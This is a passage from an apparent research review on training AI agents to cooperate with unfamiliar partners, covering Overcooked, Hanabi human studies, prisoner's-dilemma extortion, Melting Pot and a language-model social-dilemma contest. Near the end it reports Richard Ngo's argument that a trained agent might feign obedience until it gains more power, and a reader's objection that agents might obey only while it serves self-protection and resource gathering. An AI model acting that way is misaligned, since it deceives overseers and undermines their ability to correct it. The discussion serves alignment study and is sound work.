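In studies with human partners, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play, GOAT and Cross-Environment Co-Play all did at least as well as agents trained with rival methods. But the methods' developers ran those studies, and each study compared a handful of methods in a few Overcooked kitchens. Most evidence about how the methods rank comes from simulated partners, which can play millions of games. Those rankings are useful only if the agents that do best with simulated partners also do best with people.

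### Four kinds of test partner

Cross-play is the easiest test to run. Gessler and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement, because if two runs of the same method can't work together, neither agent is likely to work with a stranger. A high score is less informative, since agents trained by one method may share habits that people lack. Some researchers therefore also pair agents from different methods, which they call inter-algorithm cross-play, but those agents may not resemble people either.

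Scripted partners make it easy to see which skill a test measures, and they can follow conventions that people use. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) used hand-written bots with human-style conventions in place of an experienced human team. But a script contains only the behaviour its author thought of, and many scripts don't adapt to their partner.

A human proxy depends on which games its designers recorded. *The Hanabi Challenge* warns that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data. Unlike people, the usual proxies also don't learn during a test.

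Tests with people avoid these problems but have others. Samples are small, sessions are short, and participants are often still learning the game.

In published Hanabi scores, cross-play ranked two agents in the opposite order from play with people. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected results from earlier work in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Intentional AI, a rule-based agent, averaged 13.8 points in cross-play and 15.0 with people. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested with board game players scored about 7 points more than Intentional AI in cross-play but about 6 points less with people. The comparison is rough because the figures come from studies with different partners and players. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people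 on one online site.

### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Two agents may fail in cross-play because their conventions clash or because one of them meets a situation it never saw in training. Gessler and colleagues illustrate the second case with a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal it is from whether the number is even or odd, so the players don't need a convention. Self-play agents still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

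To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by a modified version:

1. The ten agents play games in every pairing, and the system saves every tenth state.
2. Each agent continues training with a copy of itself, but every game starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The system repeats this ten times during training.

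An agent may therefore start in the middle of a game, with plates where some other pair left them, but it never trains with a different agent. Both groups trained for the same number of steps. The table gives average points per game:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own copy | Ordinary self-play, cross-play | Saved starts, own copy | Saved starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
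| Asymmetric | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures come from unfamiliar states and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. The saved starts removed 87% of the gap between the two scores in Forced and 58% in Circuit, but only 40% in Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction. The experiment may also overstate the benefit of the saved starts, because the agents practised from states that the same ten agents had produced and then played with one another. A stricter test would use partners that had not contributed to the saved states.

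Good cross-play results may not carry over to people. In the table's first two rows, ordinary self-play agents had no trouble with one another in Cramped and Asymmetric. But when Carroll and colleagues paired such agents with people in Asymmetric, an agent sometimes waited beside the wrong pot. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues released, and in Cramped the agents got stuck when a person put plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down the same onion and picking it up again. The agents in the table came from different training runs and might have coped better, but cross-play would not have revealed the problem if none of them scattered plates.

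An agent that can keep working in a messy kitchen is useful because people make messes, but its success doesn't show that it can work out a partner's convention. This distinction affects a large literature. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* counts over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked and criticises almost all of them for varying only the partner. Agents in those studies meet new partners in a kitchen they already know, whereas a household robot would have to deal with new people and new homes at the same time.

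### Recipes that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that familiarity with the kitchen would not be enough. Each cook sees only the nearby cells. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it on a sign that a cook can read only from close by, and designers can make a wrong delivery lose points. In the new kitchens, one cook can read the sign and the other needs to know what it says. These kitchens come in three kinds:

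- In the button kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can give up some points to display it to the other. Putting an ingredient on a counter is a free signal, but it works only if the partner knows the code.
- In the feedback kitchens there is no button. The cooks do learn whether each delivery was correct, so two strangers can develop a code by trial and error.
- In the demonstration kitchens there is neither a button nor feedback, and a cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

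The table shows cross-play scores in the simpler version of each, with the score for an agent and its own copy in brackets:

| Training | Button | Feedback | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | −55 (154) | −81 (145) | 36 (172) |
| Self-play from saved states | −17 (156) | −55 (161) | 112 (170) |
| Other-Play | 4 (122) | −3 (121) | 47 (149) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 46 (64) | 6 (35) | 1 (22) |

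Self-play agents used arbitrary codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. They stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup when paired with strangers. Practice from saved states helped a lot in the demonstration kitchen and much less in the other two, so the new game tests something that the old one mostly didn't. The ranking of the methods also depends on the kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play was best in the button kitchen and worst in the demonstration kitchen, though Gessler and colleagues say their population was fairly small and a larger one might have helped.

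All the partners in these tests were trained agents. Two people might quickly agree that an onion on the counter means onion soup. An agent that understood this could do well with people and still fail in cross-play with agents that use different signals.

### What Hanabi players thought of their partners

Siu and colleagues ran a study at Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre run by MIT. They expected people to do better with a learned agent than with a rule-based one, and to prefer it. The learned agent was Other-Play, which had the best published cross-play score. The rule-based agent was SmartBot, a program that follows common human conventions. Each of 29 adults played three games with each agent, in varying order and without knowing which was which.

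The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though the study was too small to show that they were equal. But participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent they preferred, trusted, understood and so on. They were divided only on which agent took more mental effort, and some comments suggest that Other-Play was less tiring because people had given up on it. One player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after Other-Play ignored several hints.

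Three participants strongly preferred SmartBot even though each reached 24 of 25 points in a game with Other-Play. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, whereas Other-Play is designed for a partner trained for the same purpose. Most participants were experienced, which probably made the overall preference for SmartBot stronger than it would be among beginners.

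### Cross-play scores and people's ratings

MIT Lincoln Laboratory next trained for varied play styles with a method called Any-Play, in which a hidden variable sets the training partner's style. The agent earns extra reward for identifying the style from the partner's moves, so the partner has to make its styles recognisable. The researchers added Any-Play to the Hanabi agent that people had disliked, and the new version scored higher than the original when paired with more than 100 agents trained by other methods. They considered this kind of cross-play the best available predictor of how an agent would do with people, but they called the link to human preference a hypothesis and did not test it.

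In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) compared how well eight Hanabi agents played with other agents and how people rated them as teammates. Each of 241 people played four games with one of the eight and four with another, and rated both. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest average scores with agents from other methods, 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave them low ratings. People gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, which had scored between 12.5 and 14.8 with other agents. People can therefore like a learned partner, which the 2021 study had left in doubt.

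The table shows how strongly each measure was correlated with people's ratings, leaving out an agent that moved at random. A value of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with agents from other methods | 0.05 |
| Score with its own copy | 0.17 |
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Cross-play within one method (learned agents only) | 0.23 |

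The first value was not statistically significant. The others were, but they are low. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Even the score that people achieved with an agent was only weakly related to how they rated it. Obvious mistakes seem to have annoyed them. People could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and of the card plays they marked, 43% involved cards that the agent should have known it could not play.

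These results are strong evidence against using cross-play to predict which agents people like to play with. They are weaker evidence on whether it predicts agents' scores with people, because Siu and colleagues compared the measures with ratings. Without the random agent, there were also only seven agents to rank, and having 241 participants doesn't make up for that. The score with other methods may also favor typical agents, since many agents in the pool came from a few related training methods.

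The study also casts some doubt on the earlier one, because participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play comparable ratings, whereas those in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot. Siu and colleagues describe the new ratings as agreeing with their previous result, which is hard to reconcile with this difference. The newer study recruited mainly from a university's general pool of volunteers, so fewer experts may have taken part.

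### The same test for many methods

Rankings are also unreliable because each group of researchers usually picks its own test partners and tunes its own method more carefully than the others. *JaxAHT* (2026) addresses this with a common software library and a fixed set of scripted, trained and human-derived partners. It compares methods on two foraging tasks, the Cramped and Ring kitchens, and a small version of Hanabi. Methods of the same type get the same amount of training, and the researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings for most methods on each task. They chose the settings using a separate group of partners.

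Some test partners are better than others, so the comparison divides the agent's return with partner p by the best return that anyone could get with that partner:

J(π, p) / J(BR(p), p)

where BR(p) is a best response to p. If an agent scores 60 with a partner that allows 80, it gets 0.75. If it scores 100 with a partner that allows 200, it gets only 0.5. Nobody knows the exact best return in most games, and some agents beat the researchers' first estimates, which they then raised.

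No method was best on every task. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and a newer method called ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each came first at least once. Fictitious Co-Play and trajectory diversity did surprisingly well, given that later methods were meant to fix their weaknesses. Every method's results depended heavily on its settings, so some reported wins over Fictitious Co-Play may partly reflect how carefully researchers tuned it.

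Networks that explicitly model the partner helped in the two kitchens but did much worse than plain reinforcement learning in the small Hanabi game. A ranking from one game may not apply to another, even when all the partners are simulated. JaxAHT makes comparisons between methods fairer, but its human-derived partners are policies built from recordings, so it doesn't show whether the methods would rank the same with real people.

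The results are worse for agents meant to adapt as they play. An in-context reinforcement learning model takes a record of earlier play as input and adjusts its behaviour without further training, much as a language model responds to a prompt. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods in OvercookedV2. One learns from records of agents improving from beginner to expert, and the other learns to predict an expert's next action from a record of play. Both were trained on games with learned partners and then tested with scripted ones.

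Both methods often scored below a random baseline when tested with new partners and in new kitchens, and neither clearly improved as it saw more of a partner's play. The random baseline may be harder to beat than it sounds, because wrong deliveries lose points and a cook that acts at random rarely delivers anything. But the lack of improvement still matters, because Jing and colleagues kept each partner's policy fixed for the whole test, which should make adapting easier than it would be with people.

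### Ranking methods by both tests

To test whether cross-play predicts success with people, researchers would have to rank many methods by cross-play and then have people play with the same agents. They would need more than one game, and several training runs of each method because one run can be lucky. They should also record scores and preferences separately, since the Hanabi players' preferences often didn't match their scores. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for recording preferences. It draws on a Hanabi study in which 94 people played with a rule-based agent, a learned agent and another person, so their ratings of the agents can be compared with their ratings of a human partner.

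Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) plan a smaller comparison of this kind in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. Their game is a lunar lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. Their method trains an agent with partners that have human-like limits. These partners react after 140 to 190 milliseconds on average, overlook small changes in speed and tilt, and cannot press a key for less than 80 milliseconds. In a pilot with 20 people playing alone, the limited agents played more like people than unlimited agents did on 15 of 22 measures.

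Simmons and colleagues have already run the cross-play half, with ten training runs for each of four methods. The table gives the average return with new partners of the kind used in training and with partners produced by the other three methods:

| Partners in training | Same kind of partner | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Limited like people | 203 | 267 |
| Population of frozen agents | 278 | 243 |
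| Fictitious Co-Play | 280 | 233 |
| One partner that learns at the same time | 243 | 223 |

Fictitious Co-Play looks best when the test partners come from its own procedure, and its score drops by 48 points when they don't. Part of that drop is due to the limited partners, which are the hardest for every agent, and without them it is about 22 points. When the agents played with the same partners, the new method did about as well as Fictitious Co-Play and the frozen population.

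In the planned study, 100 people will play 20 rounds with an agent from each method, and will also play alone before and after. Different participants will play with agents from different training runs, so Simmons and colleagues can separate the effect of a method from chance differences between runs. They will also ask participants to rank the agents and say whether each one adapted to them.

The study will be a direct test, but it compares only four methods. Averaged over all the partners, three of them are nearly tied in cross-play, at 252, 251 and 244, and the fourth, the agent trained with a single learning partner, scores 228. The only clear prediction we can draw from these scores is that this agent will also come last with people, and a random ranking would put it last one time in four. A ranking of the ten or so methods in JaxAHT would be much harder to match by chance.

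## Does cooperation arise when interests conflict?

Players in Overcooked share a reward, so neither gains by exploiting the other. The game therefore does not test the hardest case for cooperation, in which each player can earn more by exploiting the other. AlphaStar's league did not test this case either, because opponents in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain from cooperating.

The iterated prisoner's dilemma covers the case where interests conflict. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

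### Why independent learners end up defecting

If the partner cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does, cooperating earns the agent 3q points per round on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more points per round, however often the partner cooperates.

Two reinforcement learners that start out acting at random do not yet respond to each other's moves, so each learns to defect more often. Once both always defect, a player that tries cooperating loses a point and gets nothing in return.

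Cooperating can pay if the partner retaliates. The strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, three simple strategies would score:

| Agent | With a tit-for-tat partner | With a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 |
| Always defects | 14 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |

Tit-for-tat does better than constant defection if more than one partner in 17 also plays tit-for-tat. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, expects a learner to reciprocate if half its training partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect. But learners that train only with each other usually settle on defection first, so they never encounter the mix of partners that would teach them to reciprocate.

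Cooperation is still possible in theory. If both players know which round is the last, constant defection is the only equilibrium, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. If another round is always possible, there are many equilibria, including cooperative ones, but independent learners tend not to find the cooperative ones.

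### Extorting cooperation

A player can also get an adapting partner to cooperate without treating it fairly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe strategies that guarantee a player a larger share of the gains. In their main example, the extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

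| Previous round (extortioner's move first) | Chance of cooperating now | Change from its previous move | (Own points − 1) − 3 × (partner's points − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts the previous move as 1 if the extortioner cooperated and 0 if it defected. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the extortioner can't keep cooperating more and more often, or less and less. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it must average zero too. Whatever the partner does, therefore:

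extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

Both players earn at least the 1 point of mutual defection in the long run, but the extortioner's gain above that point is three times its partner's. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and defects in 4/11. It then earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11 points per round, while its partner earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11. If the partner always defects, the extortioner soon defects forever.

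| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner that adjusts its play to raise its own score comes to cooperate, but scores much less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated this with a greedier extortioner that took five times its partner's gain. The partner reached full cooperation in every run they tried, though they did not prove that it always would. A partner that realises what is happening can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, and hope that the extortioner will settle for less.

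Two extortioners with fixed strategies average only 1 point each, because each strategy enforces a gain three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing. Extortion can lead to mutual cooperation only if the players also adapt to each other.

### Learners that don't know whom they are playing

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that training with varied partners produces players that both extort and adapt. The players were trained on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

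A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five cooperation probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, but its network received the whole history of the game, so it could work this out from the partner's moves.

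The learning agents had little direct incentive to cooperate with the random partners. In a long game, only about 7% of these partners make always cooperating more rewarding than always defecting. The agents therefore probably did not just carry over a habit of cooperating from these games.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in four steps:

1. They trained an agent only with random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise its partner's strategy during a game and switch to a good response. This is in-context learning, with no change to the network's weights.
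2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, using its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. They took two of these extortioners and trained them against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game. Those games earned more reward, so training strengthened the cooperative behaviour.
4. They trained new agents from the start on the half-and-half mix, and these learned to cooperate with each other.

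They repeated this with two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. If p(a|h) is the predicted probability of action a after history h, and Q(h, a) is the simulated future reward, the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

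p(a|h) × exp(0.01 × Q(h, a))

An advantage of 10 points therefore makes an action only about 11% more likely relative to the alternative. The network then learns from the new games, and the cycle repeats 30 times, so small changes can accumulate.

Both methods led to cooperation with the full mix. Weis and colleagues then changed the training to see what the cooperation depended on. When they told each agent which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner, the learners ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when they removed the random strategies.

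These two experiments are the best evidence that the agents cooperated because their partners varied and they didn't know which kind of partner they faced. An agent that knows it faces another learner can defect. It doesn't need to adapt to its partner's moves, so its partner can't exploit that adaptation. For the predictive method, removing the random strategies also changed the games used to pretrain the network, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing them. But the A2C agents, which had no pretraining, also defected.

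The evidence for the individual steps is more mixed. In the second step, the predictive agent earned about 0.9 points per round from the agent it was extorting, less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while the A2C agent earned about 1.25. In the third step, some pairs of A2C agents began to cooperate but later returned to mutual defection. Cooperation seems to have been more stable in the full mix than in this step alone.

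All of this evidence comes from a game with two players and two actions, where five random numbers are enough to specify a sensible range of partners. In a larger game, random action probabilities would mostly produce partners that act aimlessly, so the designers would again have to find strategies that differ in useful ways. The learners cooperated with agents from the same training process, so it is unknown how they would do with learners from a separate run.

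The agents also did not become generally cooperative. Partway through training, they often defected once they recognised that they were playing with a fixed partner that did not use something like tit-for-tat. A person who always cooperated might fare badly with such an agent, so the agent's cooperation may not reflect any concern for its partner.

### Uncertain preferences

Designers can also vary what the agents want. Baker, working at OpenAI, kept the game the same but gave each agent a share in other agents' rewards. Agent i learned from

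Tᵢ₁r₁ + Tᵢ₂r₂ + … + Tᵢₙrₙ

where rⱼ is the ordinary reward of agent j and the weights T add up to 1. This resembles team spirit in OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, except that the weights changed at random from game to game and differed between agents. In some games, an agent had no share in anyone else's reward. Each agent saw only a noisy version of the weights, and some agents knew them more precisely than others.

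In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets −2. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its own reward and 1 − w on its partner's. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2, so cooperating is better when w is below 2/3. The same threshold applies if the partner defects. An agent unsure of the weights can use its partner's behaviour as a clue, because cooperation suggests that the two share rewards.

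Baker tested the agents with the original selfish rewards and told them that they shared no rewards. Agents trained in the ordinary way always defected against each other. Those trained with random preferences mostly cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate even though training had not directly rewarded retaliation.

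Uncertainty mattered here too, since reciprocity developed faster and was more stable when the agents were less sure of the weights. It never developed when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew the weights. But Baker's threshold for reciprocity in that comparison was low. An agent counted as reciprocal if it defected just one more time in ten rounds against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator.

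The results were weaker in larger groups. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched. They learned to judge a partner by how it had treated others, an early form of reputation, but only when the weights were uncertain. In a harder test, an agent had to remember a cooperative partner and treat it better than a known defector. It succeeded only partly, and only if it had often played with older versions of the agents during training.

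Another game, called Oasis, shows that agents can cooperate at someone else's expense. Three agents compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. They can attack each other, and dead agents return after a while. With random preferences and uncertainty, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, because the other two teamed up to keep it away from the food. The average reward was higher than for selfishly trained agents, but this is hardly alignment with the excluded agent.

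### Mixed altruists

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a lasting preference instead. They used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how someone wants to divide rewards between themselves and others. An agent that earns r while the rest of its group average r̄ has the reward angle

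θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it earns as much as the average of the others, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target. An agent with a target of 75°, for example, avoids this penalty only when the others earn on average about 3.7 times as much as it does.

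McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples that grow in patches, and a patch stops regrowing if an agent eats its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Cleaning is a public good, since everyone benefits from it but only the cleaners give up time they could spend collecting apples.

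The table gives each group's total reward and how equally the agents shared it, with 1 meaning perfectly equal:

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch, total | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
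| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In populations of only altruists, most agents served the group while a few specialised in collecting the rewards. This produced the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but most agents got very little. Mixed populations had a higher median reward than uniform ones in both games, which McKee and colleagues take as a sign that varied preferences produce more capable agents.

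The comparison gives only weak support to this conclusion because the populations also differed in how altruistic they were on average. The most successful mixed populations averaged 75°, but no uniform population was tested at 75°. At 45°, where both kinds were tested, mixing preferences made little difference in Cleanup. It raised the total by 98 points in HarvestPatch, but the mixed populations' results varied widely between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of preferences helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

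These agents also played with members of their own population, so the experiment did not test cooperation with strangers. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes the link between varied preferences and success with new partners as under-explored.

### Unfamiliar groups in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind designed to measure how agents do with strangers. Researchers train agents freely in 21 games, then place them among background players they have never met. The first version had about 85 such tests. In some, the trained agents join a larger group of strangers and have to fit in with its habits. In others, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating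 when a few strangers join them.

The designers trained the background players for particular roles. In Clean Up, for example, one player cleans the river only when others are cleaning, so it rewards visitors that contribute but not free riders.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each with selfish agents, which learned from their own rewards, and prosocial agents, which shared rewards. The prosocial agents scored lower on average with strangers. In a stag hunt, where hunting the better prey is worthwhile only if others join in, two of the three kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as the selfish ones during training, but their scores with strangers were closer to those of a random agent. They were easy to exploit because they had met only cooperators in training.

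But only the prosocial agents learned to play Clean Up significantly better than a random agent, while the selfish ones never learned to maintain the public good. Sharing rewards solved one problem but created another, and Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to be able to switch between selfish and prosocial behaviour depending on their partners. These agents trained in fixed groups, without deliberately varied partners, so the results show the need for a method like that of Weis and colleagues but do not test one.

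The main Melting Pot score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues also measured the background players' rewards, which were generally higher alongside prosocial agents. The main score may therefore rank an agent that exploits others above one that benefits others but is exploited by them.

This also complicates interpretation of the 2023 Melting Pot contest. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that eight of the 23 finalist teams beat the best earlier agent on average across 51 new tests in four games. The contest ranked teams by their own agents' rewards, although the organisers define cooperative intelligence as including the promotion of everyone's welfare. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares these rewards with the background players' and supports using additional measures. Some of the successful teams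 wrote their agents' rules by hand, so their scores are not evidence about training.

### Language models in social dilemmas

The following year's contest used conversations instead of grid worlds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of situation that language-model agents played through in text. For example, merchants haggle over prices, friends agree on a pub, and contestants on a reality show talk to each other before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

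The other two are closer to Clean Up. In one, workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay. A strike works only if enough of them join. Everyone benefits from the raise, but a worker who stays at work also keeps earning wages. In the other, two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and must then contribute to the common defence.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all using the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it that handled memory, calculations and instructions. The final tests put these agents in new situations with new partners. They averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

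Before the contest, the organisers labelled each situation with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline. The lowest-scoring agents tended to be weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is roughly what retaliation does in the prisoner's dilemma.

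The low average may be due more to the model and the contest than to language models in general. Gemma 2 sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Several teams found that their agents did much better in the public practice situations than in the final ones, so the teams may have fitted their code too closely to the practice set. Far more capable models are now available, but stronger models did not reliably choose the safe option in Hayler and colleagues' light-switch game, which gives some reason for caution.

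The contest also provides little evidence about training with varied partners, because the model's weights stayed fixed. Weis and colleagues suggest that their findings may carry over to large models, which learn in context and have trained on text describing a huge range of behaviour. That is plausible, but their agents used a small recurrent network and learned only one game. Much of the variety in a language model's training text also comes with labels, such as names and descriptions of who is speaking, and in the prisoner's dilemma, labels were enough to bring back mutual defection.

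### An experiment that could decide it

A convincing test would use a game in which cooperation takes many steps and involves more than two players, such as Clean Up. Researchers would train one group of agents with varied partners whose identities are hidden, and a second group with the same partners, labelled so that the agents can tell them apart. A third group would train with partners that cooperate just as often on average but all behave alike. Including this group would avoid the problem in McKee and colleagues' comparison, where variety and average altruism changed together.

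The researchers would then pair agents from separate training runs, since agents from the same run may rely on private signals. They would also pair each agent with partners that always cooperate, always defect, or reciprocate, and record what both sides earn. If hidden variety produces cooperation, only agents trained with it should cooperate across runs while still protecting themselves from defectors. If agents cooperate only within their own run, they have learned a convention. If they earn most of their points from the constant cooperators and leave them with little, they have learned to exploit generous partners.

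Experiments should also include people playing for real money. Press and Dyson's extortioner depends on a partner that accepts any improvement in its payoff, however unfair, and a person who notices the unfairness may prefer to lose money than accept it. An agent that uses extortion to get other learners to cooperate could therefore end up in mutual defection with people. None of these experiments has tested this.

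## Which goal does the trained agent pursue?

A cooperating agent may be trying to help its partner, or it may be exploiting the partner, as the extorting learners did in the prisoner's dilemma. Even when the two share a reward, the agent's good behaviour may come from a goal that only happened to match its partner's during training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally.

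### Social pressure during training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) that the other agents in training may shape an agent's goals more than its reward does. He imagines agents rewarded for gathering food in a large simulated world. To get more food, they might learn to communicate, form coalitions and work out how their world behaves. The reward covers only food, so much of the pressure to learn these things comes from the other agents.

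Ngo compares this to human evolution, which gave people general skills and motives over a very long time. People can now learn a modern job in a few years, and that learning rarely changes their basic drives. An agent's early motives might be just as hard to change. For example, an agent that learned to amass resources might later train to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. It could give up its old goal, or it could work out that feigning obedience until it has more power serves that goal better. The agent would look like a good chief executive in either case, but Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it takes only one extra inference.

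He therefore wants designers to shape motives early. People, or characters representing them, would give the agent instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agent already tends to do, so that only obedience reliably earns reward.

The essay belongs to a sequence called *Shaping safer goals*, whose proposals Ngo describes as "speculative brainstorming". Another part of it uses the evolution of altruism as an example of how social conditions matter. Suppose an altruist gives up c points to give its partner b points, while a selfish player gives nothing. If an altruist's partner is another altruist with probability p, and a selfish player's partner is an altruist with probability q, altruists score more on average when

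b × (p − q) > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, random pairing makes p and q equal, so altruists score 1 point less than selfish players. If the pairing changes so that p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, with b and c unchanged, altruists average 1.1 points and selfish players 0.9.

Ngo also outlines a setup much like training with a partner population. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task it can't do alone. A worker earns the same reward but sees only the planner's short commands. The task keeps changing, and the worker trains with many planners so that it doesn't learn to obey only one. The planner's goal therefore varies, is hidden from the worker and is tied to the worker's reward, as in an assistance game.

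*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a similar idea, which is to train agents in environments that reward cooperation, honesty and willingness to accept correction, and to use tools to inspect what the agents have learned.

A reader of Ngo's essay objected that agents might first learn to protect themselves and gather resources, and then learn that obeying instructions helps with both. They would obey only as long as it was useful. Ngo replied that designers could introduce instructions early and choose ones that conflict with the agents' existing motives, but he agreed the concern was real.

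### Three goals that look the same

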